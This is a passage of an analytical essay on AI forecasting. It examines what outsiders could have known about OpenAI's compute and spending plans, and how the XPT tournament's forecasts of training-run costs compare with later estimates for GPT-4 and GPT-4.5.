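The evidence on language models is mostly indirect. When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, it was more than ten times the size of any other neural network ever trained, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the independent writer Gwern. Google presumably had the hardware to train a similar model earlier but, as far as outsiders knew, had not done so. Perhaps its researchers doubted that the gains from scaling would continue. Gwern says that many people expected diminishing returns and that most, Gwern included, were surprised when they didn't appear. But Google may also have had researchers who expected the gains to continue and could not get enough hardware for one model. The exhibits can't settle this, because most of what they contain about Google's plans is guesses by its competitors.

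The answer affects how much of the forecasters' errors can be attributed to missing information. Researchers at Google could read the published papers and also saw their own company's unpublished results. If they considered all that evidence and still decided not to bet on scaling, then OpenAI's advantage in 2019 was partly a difference of judgement, and outside forecasters who doubted scaling had the same doubts as well-informed researchers.

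### Gaps in the archive

Lawyers and publicists chose these documents to win a dispute about who wanted a for-profit company. GeekWire describes the exhibits from Musk's side as a partial record selected to support his claims. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal and put longer extracts beside his. Neither side had much reason to look for the emails that would best explain OpenAI's hardware plans. The trial did not test what the documents mean either, because the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

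OpenAI also redacted parts of what it published. Some of the redactions hide little of interest. In an email of December 2018, Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of a man whose name OpenAI removed. Tech Emails, an online collection of the trial documents, gives the name as "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. A longer and more interesting redaction comes directly after Altman's remarks on progress in language. In the same email, Altman offered to talk about fundraising and "evolving hardware thoughts" but preferred not to put either in writing. The archive therefore has the least detail on the subjects that a compute roadmap would cover.

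Sutskever and Brockman were also writing to a donor whose money they needed, which gave them a reason to make hardware sound decisive and success sound close.

The hardest bias to correct comes from OpenAI's success. If twenty groups had written equally confident emails in 2017 and nineteen had failed, few people would now be reading the emails from those nineteen, because companies that fail seldom end up in a trial that makes their old plans public. OpenAI's archive does preserve some failed ideas, including the merger with Cerebras and the "government project" that Brockman tentatively planned for an unknown date. Musk was just as sure of his own plan as Sutskever was of self-play. In early 2018 he wrote that Tesla was the only path that could even hope to compete with Google.

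## What outsiders could have read at the time

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI needed a massive data centre. Less than four months later, the company published much of the reasoning behind that plan in a blog post. *AI and compute* (16 May 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months (roughly a tenfold increase each year).

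### The compute trend and its critics

OpenAI's chart covered well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. Where a paper described its model fully, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had trained for five or six days on two GPUs, which comes to about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, took about 1,860. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with the 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero.

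OpenAI thought the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing for several more years if there was enough economic incentive, because the hardware for those runs had cost less than $10 million while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It expected cost to limit the growth eventually. Brockman's written statement to Congress on 26 June, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (House Science Committee, 2018), was firmer. In it, he said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and that compute could increase substantially every year for at least five years. He also said that data was becoming less of a bottleneck, citing a language model that OpenAI had trained on unlabelled books.

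Two outsiders soon argued that the trend could not last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when it would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year, but its price was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment had to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which Carey estimated had cost about $10 million, that cost would reach $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend $200 billion could sustain the trend for five or six years, and much cheaper chips might add three or four more. Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast bold.

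Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the same data were a reason to expect less from AI. People who assumed that compute was growing at the pace of Moore's law would have expected about a 12-fold increase in six years, or roughly one tenfold step. The actual increase was 300,000-fold, or about five and a half steps, so each step had produced only a fifth as much progress as they thought. If compute then stopped growing so quickly, progress would slow too, leaving AI at a disappointing level. Garfinkel pointed out that in other fields, such as drug research, people usually treat fast-rising inputs as a bad sign.

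AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published both essays as guest posts. Its own page, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), only recorded OpenAI's figures and noted that nobody at the project had checked the calculations.

Carey and Garfinkel were right that growth would slow, and it did almost at once. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, the compute used in the largest training run would have grown about 130-fold in the two years after OpenAI's post. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Growth then picked up again. Epoch AI reports a fivefold increase per year since 2020, which is a doubling about every five months.

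But companies had not run out of money when the trend broke. Although Carey had said that his dates were upper limits on how long growth could last, a common estimate of GPT-3's compute cost was $5 million, or 1/4,000 of the $20 billion at which he thought a company would have to stop.

Garfinkel's expectation of disappointing progress did worse. OpenAI's chart tracked the largest training run in any field, which in 2018 was for a system that played Go. The largest language system on the chart was a neural translation model, at 79 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 46 times as much compute. Compute for language was still growing quickly while the overall record barely moved, so a forecaster interested in language benchmarks needed a separate trend for language. The appendix to OpenAI's post contained the numbers for one.

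### The money and the machine

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company in a post called *OpenAI LP*. OpenAI said it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned when starting OpenAI" and would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. In a private email less than three months earlier, Musk had demanded billions a year.

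Microsoft's $1 billion investment followed on 22 July. In its announcement, *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2019) said its work required a lot of capital for computational power, and that the two companies would build a platform on Microsoft's cloud that would "scale to AGI". The announcement did not mention the option for a second billion. The *New York Times* reported that Microsoft could pay in instalments over ten years, an average of $100 million a year. Brockman then told TechCrunch that the investment was in cash and that OpenAI planned to spend it in less than five years, "and possibly much sooner".

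A billion dollars in under five years is more than $200 million a year, at least six times OpenAI's entire revenue in 2017. Some of it would go to salaries, but OpenAI had only about 100 employees. A forecaster who read the statement in July 2019 had good reason to expect training runs far larger than any OpenAI had done.

That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised. Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, reported the remark alongside criticism from Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, who called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project". So outsiders had heard about the plan, but some well-qualified ones did not take it seriously.

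"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published by Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020, gave outsiders a way to estimate how much larger models would improve. Its largest models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers saw no sign that the trends were flattening, though they said this had to happen eventually. They also showed how a lab should divide a billion-fold increase in compute between larger models and more data, which suggested that the lab did not plan to stay small. Their formula for model size implied that a model 117 times as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have a loss about 30% lower, given enough text and training.

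Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown and colleagues, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of that size, with 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could do many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Microsoft had announced OpenAI's new supercomputer earlier the same month. According to a *New Yorker* passage reprinted by ArtsJournal, the supercomputer had 10,000 GPUs, twice as many as Sutskever had asked for in 2017, and Microsoft claimed it was among the five most powerful in the world.

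Journalists had also reported on OpenAI's beliefs by then. Karen Hao's *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI’s bid to save the world* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2020) described two theories of how to reach AGI. One holds that the techniques already exist and researchers have to scale and assemble them, and the other that the field needs a new paradigm. Hao placed OpenAI firmly on the side of scaling.

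### Forecasts that scaling would continue

Gwern drew the boldest conclusion from GPT-3. Since it had cost only about $5 million, Gwern argued, labs could afford models with trillions of parameters, and runs with 100 to 1,000 times the compute were likely. He had expected returns to diminish by about 100 billion parameters, because results from several other large models suggested that the curves were starting to bend, but GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and still on the curve.

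Gwern's essay forecast the growth in compute well. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, xAI's Grok 4 took about 1,500 times as many operations to train as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier. The essay was wrong about how other labs would react. It called an arms race unlikely because the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger networks with more data and compute will keep getting more intelligent, was so unpopular. Gwern has revised the essay since 2020, so parts of it may reflect hindsight, but it still contains that mistake.

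Another forecaster erred in the other direction. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a LessWrong post from July 2020, argued that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so spending $1 billion on one model seemed entirely plausible. Nine months later no such project had appeared, and the author called the post "pretty 'shrill'". The companies had the money, but persuading the people who controlled it had proved much harder than expected.

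In the comments on that post, Gwern argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had no secret giant model because they did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. Gwern thought Google Brain was too focused on practical products, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence one module at a time. Gwern was guessing from published papers and public remarks, but Google did not produce a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 in the following months, which is consistent with the guess.

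Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, in August 2021, before joining OpenAI. In the scenario, language models kept improving and companies built elaborate systems around them. Many start-ups sold model-based products that didn't quite work, and people kept arguing about whether the models really understood anything. Much of this happened. Kokotajlo later recalled that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the post about right at the time, and that it had seemed less wild to them than to everyone else. He attributed good forecasts like this to watching the right things while few others were, then making fairly basic extrapolations.

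By May 2022, this took much less foresight. In *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern listed large models from DeepMind, Google and Facebook and noted that the scaling curves still had not flattened. The XPT began the following month.

### What Altman said about GPT-4

OpenAI's Sam Altman revealed some of the company's plans for GPT-4 while taking questions at an online meetup. The invitation, *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup* (JoshuaFox, 2021), gave the date as 5 September 2021. One participant posted notes, which were later taken down at Altman's request, but The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4* had summarised them. By this account, GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need far more compute. Better data, better algorithms and more careful fine-tuning would also improve it. Altman said that sales of access to GPT-3 were profitable but could not pay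 for the next generation of AI.

These remarks came 11 months before GPT-4 finished training. A forecaster who trusted them could have expected a large increase in compute and guessed that OpenAI would soon need more money. But the notes also described GPT-4 as text-only, and the model OpenAI announced in 2023 accepted images as well, so either the plan changed or the notes were wrong. People who attended the meetup disagreed about what Altman had said, and commenters on *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset* were still arguing over whether he had described GPT-4 as a variant of GPT-3 trained for longer.

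Some second-hand inside information was less accurate, and outsiders who relied on it would have been worse off than those who ignored it. In August 2021 the chief executive of the chip company Cerebras told *Wired*, citing a conversation with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years. Altman denied the parameter count at the meetup, and GPT-4 came out 19 months after the interview.

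### How long the plans stayed private

The inside dates in this table for 2017 and 2018 come from the earliest known documents, so those lags may have been longer.

| Fact | Known inside OpenAI | Public | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress depends heavily on larger experiments | June 2017 | May 2018 | 11 months |
| OpenAI wants billions of dollars | July 2017 | March 2019 | 20 months |
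| Sutskever's request for 5,000 GPUs | July 2017 | Late 2024 | Over 7 years |
| OpenAI is seeking investors | August 2018 | March 2019 | 7 months |
| Microsoft's first $1 billion | July 2019 | July 2019 | Under a month |
| Scaling laws for language models | 2019 | January 2020 | About a year at most |
| Size of the new supercomputer | After July 2019 | May 2020 | 10 months at most |
| Microsoft's next investment, up to $2 billion | March 2021 | January 2023 | 22 months |
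| Talks on a further $10 billion | Summer 2022 | October 2022 | 2 to 4 months |
| GPT-4's training compute | August 2022 or earlier | Left out of the March 2023 report | No official figure at release |

The general direction of the scaling bet had been public since March 2019, more than three years before the XPT. The most important secret during the tournament, apart from GPT-4 itself, was Microsoft's second investment. A careful outsider could have inferred from OpenAI's public statements about its need for money that another large deal was likely, but public sources did not reveal the amount, the date or the size of the training run it would help pay for.

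OpenAI also became more secretive as its bet on scaling grew. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and training compute, but the GPT-4 report gave neither, so outsiders had no official figure for extending the compute trend.

Some of OpenAI's public statements were also poor guides to what it did next. In March 2019 it said it was focusing exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products. That July it said building a product to cover its costs would mean changing its focus. A year later it was selling access to GPT-3. OpenAI may have meant what it said in 2019, but anyone who took those statements as a forecast would have underestimated how much revenue it would have to spend on compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised Hao's reporting as also finding a gap between the company's public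 statements and its private behaviour.

### The danger of hindsight

Quoting Gwern and Kokotajlo can make the public record look clearer than it was, because many confident public claims from those years were wrong, including some of OpenAI's own. If the 3.5-month doubling time that Brockman cited to Congress had held for five years, the largest training run would have grown about 150,000-fold. It probably grew a few hundredfold, doubling by 2020 and then growing about fivefold a year for three years. An outsider who believed OpenAI in 2018 would have greatly overpredicted compute.

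Gwern raised a version of this problem in 2020, when he called the scaling hypothesis an extreme fringe theory that happened to be correct. The ancient Greeks had excellent reasons to reject the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and most AI researchers may have had equally good reasons to doubt scaling. If so, the researchers' forecasts were reasonable when they made them.

That defence works well for 2018, when outsiders had a chart of rising compute but no published formula connecting compute to language model performance. It is weaker after May 2020. Kaplan and colleagues had published their curves before GPT-3 appeared, and GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than any model they had tested, then extended those curves. Forecasters could compare the prediction with the result, so they did not need to know in advance which commentator would be right.

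Outsiders could learn much less about spending from the test. The overhang post and Gwern's essay started from the same model and the same cost estimate, yet the post predicted an arms race within months and the essay called one unlikely. From mid-2020, a careful outsider should therefore have expected models to keep improving as they got larger, but should have given a wide range of dates for when anyone would pay for them.

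## Forecasts of how much labs would spend

The XPT's organisers asked participants to forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the participants were still debating the answer. The training run had cost several times more than any they knew of. Spending is an unusually good case for the counterfactual test because outsiders later estimated this cost, which the participants didn't know.

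### How the tournament worked

Sources disagree about how many of the 169 participants were superforecasters. Rose Hadshar, who analysed the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. There were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, because Williams, in a post also written with the institute, reports that 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey.

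The superforecasters had either earned that label in a 2015 study or done very well in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The institute found the experts through advertisements and by approaching academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. About 31 superforecasters and between 14 and 21 experts answered the questions about compute. Only five or six of those experts specialised in AI, so the experts' median mostly reflects the views of people from other fields.

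The tournament had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each team wrote up its best argument for its median, along with the case for higher and lower numbers. By the last stage, participants had seen one another's forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions. Waiting until 2050 to award prizes was impractical, so on some questions they also rewarded people for predicting their peers' forecasts. This reward may have discouraged participants from straying far from the group.

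### A median of $35 million

The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. The experts had started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Three months of discussion therefore mostly moved the group that did better on this question in the wrong direction.

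The forecasts for later years were even lower relative to what followed. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports superforecaster medians for 2024 and 2050 that imply spending would double every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest experiment of 2050 would cost about $300 million.

Participants also gave 5th and 95th percentiles, from which Hadshar worked out a range of growth rates:

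| Source | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% |
| XPT experts | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 34% to 91% |

The experts' highest figure is well below Epoch AI's lowest, though the ranges are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI's is an 80% interval for the growth rate itself. Epoch AI also had an advantage because, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, it drew on a 2023 analysis of past training costs that nobody in the tournament could have read.

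Epoch AI built a model that estimates when AI will be transformative, meaning that world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous record. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures for spending and algorithmic progress. Growth in spending accounted for more of the difference than anything else.

### Why they expected so little

The teams' written arguments survive and can be compared with what was public in 2022. The most common approach was to multiply the cost of current projects by a modest factor. One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck" at around $10 million for several years, and put AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program from 2017, in the same range as PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in April 2022. Another calculated that, on OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, the largest training run of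 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million.

This was careful work, since the 2018 trend really had broken. What the teams could not see was that the plateau had already ended.

Some of the other arguments were weaker. One team cited a note from AI Impacts, apparently Carey's essay, for the claim that the trend would hit a limit of $200 billion in 2023 or 2024. That limit was 20,000 times the $10 million at which costs were supposedly stuck. It could rule out a lasting return to the 2018 trend, but it didn't help predict whether the next run would cost $35 million or $300 million.

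Several forecasters drew wrong conclusions from the Chinchilla scaling laws. DeepMind had used these laws to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on far more text than was usual for its size. One team inferred that there would not be enough text to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, and wrote that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla".

This leads to a low estimate. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so at that ratio a model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times as many as GPT-3. At GPT-3's cost per operation, that would cost roughly $18 million.

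But the Chinchilla laws only describe how to divide compute between model size and training data, not how much compute a lab should buy, and the supposed shortage of text was a separate guess. Press reports collected by Fortune (2024) put GPT-4 at 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, or 14 to 26 times the size of Chinchilla. The notes from Altman's 2021 meetup mentioned far more compute, which should have made the team more cautious.

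Other forecasters pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, expected cheaper chips to offset the demand for bigger models, or wondered whether the recent spending had just been "researchers showing off". Those who argued for high forecasts cited competition between rich companies, the money AI products might earn, and the possibility of a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

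Almost no forecasters allowed for secret training runs, even though the question covered unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. Hadshar found that XPT forecasters did not highlight this possibility. The summary of their arguments mentions hidden experiments only as a reason to forecast a lower number.

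Forecasters could have avoided this mistake without knowing anything about GPT-4. A superforecaster who expected the largest published run to cost $35 million and accepted Cotra's guess would have forecast between $70 million and $280 million.

### What GPT-4 cost

There are at least five answers to the question of what GPT-4 cost, because people count different things.

| What is counted | GPT-4 |
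|---|---|
| Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate in 2023 | $60 million |
| Renting the same chips from a cloud company | About $80 million |
| Altman's figure | "More than" $100 million |
| Buying all the hardware | $800 million |

The first and last figures come from Cottier and colleagues. For the first, they start from the chips' value when training began and assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as newer chips improve. The $80 million comes from using cloud prices, which they find give figures about twice as high on average. They think using cloud prices overstates the cost for big labs, which own their chips or negotiate discounts.

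Altman may have been counting more than the final run. Labs also spend compute on experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total is 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For GPT-4, that would be between $48 million and $160 million, excluding researchers' pay. Salaries and shares made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail.

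The XPT question was about compute for a single experiment, so neither the $800 million nor a figure that includes salaries is a fair comparison. The $60 million is a reasonable middle value, and is the figure Hadshar compared with the forecasts.

### How much of the error was the secret?

The best candidate for the most expensive training run of 2024 is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024, which is within the deadline, though outsiders could not see it at the time. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $400 million at rental prices, five times the equivalent figure for GPT-4. Applying that ratio to the $60 million figure gives $300 million for GPT-4.5 on the same basis.

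Two rougher methods give similar answers. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they reached $290 million by the end of 2024. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the most expensive run as of July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. If the cost grew at a constant rate over that period, it had reached about $210 million by the end of 2024.

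At $300 million, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of 8.6. Errors in spending multiply, so it helps to take logarithms, which turn the factors into a sum:

ln(300/35) = ln(60/35) + ln(300/60)

2.15 = 0.54 + 1.61

The first term on the right is the gap between the forecast and what GPT-4 had already cost. The second is the growth from GPT-4 to the end of 2024. By this calculation, the hidden cost of GPT-4 accounts for 25% of the error and unforeseen growth for 75%.

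The experts' forecast shows a flaw in this split. Their median was $60 million, so the first term is zero and the split attributes none of their error to GPT-4's cost being secret. But the experts knew no more about that cost than the superforecasters did. They had expected costs to rise to $60 million by the end of 2024, not knowing that costs were already that high.

The calculation assumes that a superforecaster who learned about GPT-4 would only have raised the forecast from $35 million to $60 million, which implies that no lab would spend more on a run in the following two years. Few people would react like that. The teams thought the largest runs cost about $10 million, so their $35 million forecast meant a 3.5-fold increase. Someone who kept that multiplier and corrected the starting point would have forecast $210 million. Not knowing about GPT-4 then accounts for 83% of the error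 (ln(210/35), or 1.79, out of 2.15).

The shares also depend on the cost at the end of 2024:

| Cost at the end of 2024 | Share due to the secret if the forecast rises only to $60 million | Share if the forecaster keeps the 3.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $210 million | 30% | 100% |
| $300 million | 25% | 83% |
| $400 million | 22% | 74% |

The higher shares seem closer to the truth for 2024, though they depend on one team's starting figure of $10 million, and other forecasters may have used a different one. News of a $60 million run, a sixfold jump, would have refuted the main argument for slow growth, which was that costs were not rising. Some forecasters would then probably have raised the multiplier as well.

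It is also hard to show that a careful outsider would have done much better without the secret information. A forecaster who started with $10 million for PaLM in April 2022 and applied Epoch AI's later range of 34% to 91% growth a year would have predicted between $22 million and $58 million for the end of 2024, with $35 million in the middle. The rate of 2.4-fold a year gives a better answer, about $110 million, but Cottier and colleagues published it only in 2024. An energetic forecaster might have found the faster trend earlier by estimating the costs of many individual models, but that would have been a research project.

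### The forecasts for 2050

The long-range forecasts are much harder to excuse. On the estimates above, the largest run reached the superforecasters' implied median for 2050 in 2024.

The superforecasters' forecasts would still have been too low if they had known about GPT-4. If they had started from $60 million instead of $10 million and multiplied all their forecasts by six, their median for 2050 would have been about $1.8 billion. Poleg's tenfold rise puts the most expensive run at about $600 million by July 2026, after roughly doubling every year. At that pace, the cost would pass $1.8 billion in early 2028.

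The problem with the forecast is its growth rate, and OpenAI wasn't hiding any fact that would have corrected it. Spending on the largest training runs had risen from well under a million dollars to around $10 million within a decade, and companies with tens of billions in cash were competing. A forecaster could reasonably have expected growth to slow at some point, but a doubling time of 8.4 years requires the slowdown to start almost immediately and last a quarter of a century.

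Another XPT question works as a control because it didn't depend on anything labs kept secret. The organisers asked forecasters to predict the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power on a widely used processor. According to Hadshar, by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power a dollar could buy was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024. Definitions may explain some of the gap, since the forecasters had to use a chip's retail price at launch. But some of them relied on outdated figures, even though current prices were public, and unknowingly predicted that the cheapest computing would cost more in future than it already did.

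### Outsiders who expected more

Cotra's forecast is the best evidence that outsiders could have done better with public information. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates when the compute needed for transformative AI will be affordable, which required her to predict spending. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double about every two and a half years after that.

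She did not start from the cost of current projects. For the near term she relied on OpenAI's 2018 trend, on the resources of companies like Google, and on the excitement about deep learning, which she thought would persuade several firms to risk a few hundred million dollars on experiments that made little revenue. For the long term she worked backwards from what a company could afford:

- The relevant companies had $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and were worth about ten times as much, and could probably borrow up to half of their value.
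- One of them could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040 on a project to build transformative AI.
- The whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

Spending would have to double roughly every two years to grow from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. She assumed that growth would slow later and that spending would not exceed 1% of the largest economy's output, the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

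If the tenfold rise in Poleg's chart was steady, the largest run cost about $400 million at the end of 2025. Cotra's central forecast would then be too high by a factor of 2.4, and her conservative forecast of $300 million would be slightly low. She made both forecasts two years before the XPT, when GPT-4 did not exist. XPT forecasters knew her report, and one team said its main disagreement was between people who multiplied present costs and people who followed Cotra.

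Cotra's success was partly luck. She also thought it quite likely that some lab would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021, and no such runs are known. In the summer of 2022, her forecasts would have looked much too high. That August, she became less confident in her forecast of a billion-dollar run because technology shares had fallen. XPT forecasters cited the same fall when they wrote about spending cuts.

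Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment, is more favorable to Cotra. It compares her assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Both were "pretty close" on willingness to spend. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. They assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200%.

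That error seems to have come at least partly from how Cotra made her estimate, and not only from labs keeping many of their methods private. She based it mostly on one public paper about image classifiers, and wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other major component of the model. She also lowered the paper's rate of progress because she expected progress on a broad task to be slower than on a narrow one. Later research found that the rate depends heavily on the difficulty of the task, and that methods improve faster on hard tasks.

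### A tournament that overestimated compute

Outsiders did not always underestimate hardware. In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Prieto checked where each outcome fell in the range Metaculus had predicted. If forecasts are unbiased, outcomes should be spread evenly across that range, and they were when he considered all the questions together. But when he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both progress in compute and the number of papers researchers would publish.

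This only appears to contradict the XPT, because the compute questions here covered the performance that a dollar buys on the best graphics chip and the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Prieto notes that most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations, and that some of the fastest have no GPUs. Neither is a measure of how much OpenAI was spending. A lab can train a much bigger model by buying more chips, even in a year when chips barely improve.

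The result still rules out one simple explanation for the benchmark errors, which is that forecasters expected hardware to improve too slowly. If they had, their hardware forecasts would have been too low as well. Either they didn't anticipate how much labs would spend on the hardware, or they misjudged what models would be able to do with it.

It also counts against the idea that forecasters are always too cautious about technology. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the XPT's first results in 2025, it found that participants had been much too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. The superforecasters' caution about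 AI spending was therefore not part of a general habit, and needs an explanation specific to AI.

### What outsiders can see now

If secrecy caused much of the 2024 error, forecasts should have improved once estimates of GPT-4's cost were available, and there is some sign that they did. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the first year to resolve did so at $178 million. The community's median was $128 million, and the middle half of its range, from $60 million to $214 million, included the outcome. The median was off by a factor of 1.4, far less than the XPT's 8.6. The comparison favors Metaculus, however, because its users can keep updating their forecasts as the resolution date approaches, whereas XPT forecasters had to stop more than two years before theirs.

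Outsiders now also know far more about the companies' total spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI, made in 2021, stayed secret for 22 months. Some of Anthropic's commitments are now public years before the capacity comes online, and researchers can use satellite images to track data centre construction.

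These figures are company totals, which also cover experiments and serving customers, while the XPT question was about the cost of the largest run. At threefold growth a year, OpenAI's spending would multiply by almost 40 between March 2023 and July 2026, but the cost of the most expensive known run rose only about tenfold. A forecaster who assumed that both would grow at the same rate would have expected the largest run to cost more than $2 billion by now, instead of about $600 million. Even the rate that Cottier and colleagues had fitted to the runs themselves, 2.4-fold a year, would have given about $1.1 billion.

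The $600 million figure may also be too low. It covers only models that outsiders know about and whose cost they can estimate. A more expensive training run could already be finished, as GPT-4's was during the XPT and GPT-4.5's was at the end of 2024.

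## Capability forecasts made while stronger models were unreleased

GPT-4's test scores, like its cost, were secret during the XPT and remained secret until OpenAI announced the model, about seven months after training ended.

Two other efforts collected forecasts around the time of the XPT. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. A year earlier, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, had started a contest to forecast benchmark scores, and he describes it in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

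| Date | Forecasters | Labs |
|---|---|---|
| August to September 2021 | Enter Steinhardt's contest | Altman describes plans for GPT-4 |
| 30 June 2022 | Reach the contest's first deadline | Google publishes its maths model, Minerva |
| June to early August 2022 | Answer the AI Impacts survey | OpenAI is finishing GPT-4's training |
| October 2022 | Make most of their final XPT forecasts | GPT-4 is about two months old |
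| March 2023 | Learn GPT-4's scores | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |

The survey overlapped with GPT-4 less than people often suppose. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote on 4 August that AI Impacts had "just finished" collecting answers, so OpenAI had few or no final GPT-4 scores to hide from the respondents. The XPT is a better example because most participants gave their last answers after the scores existed.

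Someone who had entered both the XPT and Steinhardt's contest wrote in the comments on Steinhardt's follow-up post, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), that they had skipped the MMLU question, among others, because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public. Another commenter thought that prediction markets should welcome inside information. A third replied that anyone who had signed a confidentiality agreement was obliged not to use it.

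### The biology exam

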